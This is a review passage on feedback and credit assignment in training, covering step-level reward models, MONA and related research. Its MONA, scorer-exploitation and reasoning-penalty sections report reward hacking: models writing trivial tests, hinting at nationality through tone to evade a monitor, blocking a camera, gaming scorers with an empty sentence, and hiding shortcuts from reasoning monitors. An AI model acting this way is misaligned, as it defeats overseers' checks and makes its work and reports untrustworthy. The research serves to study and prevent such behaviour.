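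For example, a personnel manager gets task information if he hears that a work sample deserves twice the weight of an interview, and cognitive information if he hears that he has been giving the interview twice the weight of the work sample. According to Holzworth, the review found that cognitive feedback improved performance overall, and that the task information in it was responsible for the improvement.

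Balzer and colleagues tested the parts separately in 1992. They had 133 undergraduates predict how many games baseball teams would win, then repeat the task a week later with one of four kinds of feedback or none. Students whose feedback included task information did better than those who received none.

Cognitive information alone probably helps less because it describes a habit without showing whether the habit is a mistake. The manager can't correct the weight of the interview without knowing what it should be. The two kinds can work well together. In an experiment by Wigton and colleagues, a computer program showed medical students how the weight they gave each piece of clinical information compared with the correct weight. These students learned to diagnose urinary tract infections more accurately than students who found out only whether each diagnosis was right.

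A description of the task is useful to people who can act on it and don't already know what it says. In 1981 Hendrix and Dudycha told some of their 150 participants how the cues related to the answer, but those recipients who had no statistical training couldn't use the information. When the cues had meaningful names, participants did very well without any feedback.

### Marking a model's working

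A process reward model scores each step of a solution, much as a teacher marks each line of a proof. An early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), found that on school-level problems, feedback on final answers produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it.

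Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's verify step by step*, emphasised the gain in right answers. They had people check each step of a model's solutions to harder, competition-style problems and trained a scorer to predict those judgements. They then compared it with a scorer trained only on whether final answers were right. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the step scorer's advantage at about 8 per cent, and estimates that a developer would otherwise need about eight times as much training compute for the same improvement.

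The two findings are compatible. Harder problems leave more room for a wrong step, and Lightman's scorers only picked the best of many finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained against the scorers, so it couldn't learn their weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, the collection that Lightman and colleagues released, are wrong.

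### Recovering step rewards from totals

People have to be paid to check steps, so it matters how much a model can learn from results alone. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from results isn't much harder than learning from rewards for each step.

They assume that each step earns a hidden reward and that the learner sees only the total. If two attempts differ in one action and their totals are 0.7 and 0.5, that action accounts for the difference of 0.2. With many overlapping attempts, a program can estimate all the step rewards together by choosing those that minimise:

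Σ (sum of estimated step rewards − observed total)²

The developer can then fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of attempts and use any training method that needs them. When these estimates are used to predict a new policy's average reward, the error is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of attempts, |R| the number of reward rules under consideration, and δ the accepted risk that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how well the attempts represent what the new policy will do. For a given error, the number of attempts the bound requires grows with H³ × C. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the required attempts by eight, which is a large increase but much slower growth than the exponential growth many researchers had expected.

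For situations that are common in the data, the proof rules out estimates that fit the totals but badly overrate one step and underrate another. What happens after such a situation doesn't depend on how the agent got there. So if the errors before it varied from attempt to attempt, the errors after it couldn't consistently cancel them.

Coverage is the condition that matters most for language models. Its measure, C, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old attempts did. Suppose a task has 50 two-way choices, the old attempts made each choice at random, and the new policy always takes the first option.

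| What counts as the situation | C |
|---|---|
| Only the number of the current step | 2 |
| Everything the agent has done so far | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ |

In the first case, the old attempts took the new policy's action half the time at every step. In the second, only one old attempt in 2⁵⁰ would have reached the last step by the same route and then made the same choice. A language model is in the second case because its situation is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues note that when each token is an action, covering the steps essentially means covering whole attempts. For a long task, the bound is then too large to be useful. Models can still learn from results on such tasks, as Golubev's coding agents did, because a network can apply what it learned from one text to similar ones. But the theorem doesn't explain that success or guarantee that it will continue.

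*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up involving three of the same researchers, studies agents that gather their own data. (This is not the Chen who reviewed long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*.) The paper includes a similar positive result, but also a problem that is much harder to learn from totals than from step rewards. The problem has only two steps, so its length doesn't make it hard. Its reward depends on d unknown numbers, and the attempts needed grow roughly with d² when the agent sees step rewards, but exponentially with d when it sees only totals.

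Adding up the rewards for each step can lose information the learner could use. Suppose the second reward cancels the first unless the first step was almost exactly right. Nearly all attempts then get the same total, even though the separate rewards would have led the learner towards the answer.

The theorem also uses "step reward" in a narrow sense, to mean one of the parts that add up to the total reward. A coding agent whose only reward is a pass or fail at the end earns 0 for every earlier step, so showing it these zeros would teach it nothing. A programmer who marks the twelfth turn as a mistake adds knowledge about programming. The theorem doesn't cover such added knowledge, so it can't show that it is unnecessary.

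### Step scores made from results

Developers can also score steps without a human judge by letting a model finish the task many times from each step and counting the successes. Jia and colleagues proved that how the developer uses the counts matters. Suppose two plans each have two steps, and the existing policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time from the start. The first two rows show how often the existing policy would succeed if it took over at that point.

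| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after the first step | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success after the second step | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sum of the chances | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the changes, starting from 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Plan B always works, but its first step looks poor because the existing policy usually follows it with the wrong second step. Rewarding each step with the chance of success favours Plan A. Rewarding the change in that chance instead favours Plan B, because the changes add up to the final chance minus the starting one. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding the change has the same best policy as the original reward, whichever policy is used to estimate the chance of success.

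This method, like those that redistribute the final reward, gives the learner a score for each step but no new information about the task. If an agent can pass the tests by weakening them, the step that weakens them gets a high score because it raises the chance of passing.

### Rewarding a plan for its promise

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to prevent this by keeping later results out of the reward for earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. In MONA, an overseer's forecast replaces what follows:

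ordinary credit = reward now + rewards that follow

MONA credit = reward now + overseer's estimate of the action's prospects

Feedback on steps is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a reward for a later one. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the cheating, because an action they consider pointless or harmful gets no credit for a later payoff.

#### The experiments

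In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests on validity and correctness but not thoroughness. This score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests are both correct, so each set earns 0.1. The program then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they earn a total of 1.1, compared with 0.7 for the thorough tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on its own 0.1, so it gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests.

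The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so they were trivial to pass. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same step scores, so those scores alone did not prevent the cheating. The model cheated under ordinary training because the program's reward also trained the step that wrote the tests, which MONA does not allow.

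In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality by tone. Its output was positive about a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but negative about an English teacher with the same figures, citing "very little disposable income". When the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model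 scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap didn't change its performance.

The third experiment used a simple grid, in which an agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a setting where the agent did the task well without cheating.

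They also tried replacing the overseer's opinion in the loan task with an actual result. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from each rewritten application, and the success of that decision was the approval score for the rewrite. The cheating returned because rewrites that hinted at nationality led to better decisions. Step scores based on results can have this flaw whenever cheating can improve the result.

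#### The plans it cannot learn

MONA's main drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until they understood it after the game. An overseer who shared their first opinion would have discouraged the move.

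Suppose an overseer gives a small patch a 60 per cent chance of fixing a bug and a complete rewrite only 30 per cent, but the patch passes the tests 60 per cent of the time and the rewrite 90 per cent. Ordinary training favours the rewrite, while MONA favours the patch. MONA loses 30 percentage points of real success if the rewrite is better engineering than the overseer realised, but avoids a hack if the rewrite passes by weakening the tests. The scores are the same in both cases, so the choice of method depends on whether the tests or the overseer can be trusted more.

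MONA would also fail to teach the factory manager that maintenance is worthwhile. The reward for today's decision never includes output six months later, so the manager would learn to maintain the machines only if the overseer already thought it worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score equals the total reward an expert would earn from the next situation onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But the quality of the agent's long-term planning still depends on the overseer's.

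MONA also doesn't stop cheating that fits within one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that just listed the expected answers. The steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. The experiments with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how MONA would work for a coding agent whose overseer has to judge each of 64 turns. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

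### Exploiting the step scorer

Process reward models, like other model judges, can have flaws that a model in training can exploit on every problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. The first of the two process reward models they tried, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success after each step, and they used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent.

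To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43 per cent) of that gain. This part came from wording that the scorer favoured. By comparison, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores that a larger Skywork model gave them by only 0.02 on average. The other 57 per cent of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the mathematics improved, since hardly any of the answers were right. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

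The second scorer, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score that any step received. The policy soon answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Each step in a real solution is another chance for an error, but this sentence contained nothing that could be wrong, so it earned a perfect score without solving any of the problems.

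The second scorer had looked safer in an earlier test. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised a Skywork scorer's average from 0.24 to 0.95, but the Qwen scorer's average fell. The search could only add text to existing solutions, so it missed the weakness that reinforcement learning exploited by removing the solution.

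These problems were too hard for such a small model, so it produced few right answers to reinforce during training and might have learned little even with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi report a fairer test by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the model could already solve most of the problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school-level problems, fell from 71.1 to 31.2 per cent when a process reward model supplied the reward.

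### Penalising what a model writes

Step feedback carries a further risk when the steps are a model's written reasoning, because developers read that reasoning to see what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

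A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by continuing to use it without writing about it, which also preserves any reward the shortcut brings. A developer who counted only how often the model wrote about the shortcut would have thought the penalty had worked. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A model may leave something out even when it isn't penalized for mentioning it. In one of the loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so it rarely produced an open mention for the reward to reinforce.

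### When a step score adds information

Feedback on steps adds information when it distinguishes between attempts that had the same result. Suppose two solutions reach the right answer, one by sound algebra and the other through two mistakes that cancel. Both get an outcome reward of 1, but someone who checks the algebra can tell them apart. The judge that penalised unneeded searches also added information, because a right answer had received the same reward with or without a search.

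A scorer trained only to predict final results from past attempts has no such extra information. It may still speed up learning by giving each step a less noisy score, but the policy can exploit its mistakes too. This objection applies to the first scorer in Tiwari's experiments, which estimates the chance of success.

In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang treats process reward models and judges as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against what actually follows from a step. For a coding agent, that means running the restored-state comparison on highly rated turns. The comparison would need sound tests, because otherwise a turn that weakens the tests would also seem to deserve its rating. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model that isn't updated loses accuracy as the policy changes, so the comparison would also have to be repeated during training.

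Agrawal and colleagues used step scores more sparingly, consulting the process reward model only when every attempt in a group had failed. This avoided the hacking they had seen when the model supplied the whole reward. The results of such a group give GRPO no training signal, so even a rough judgement of the steps can help. The method has had little testing, and the empty sentence that fooled the Qwen scorer could still score highest in a group where every attempt fails, though it would score below any attempt that gave the right answer.
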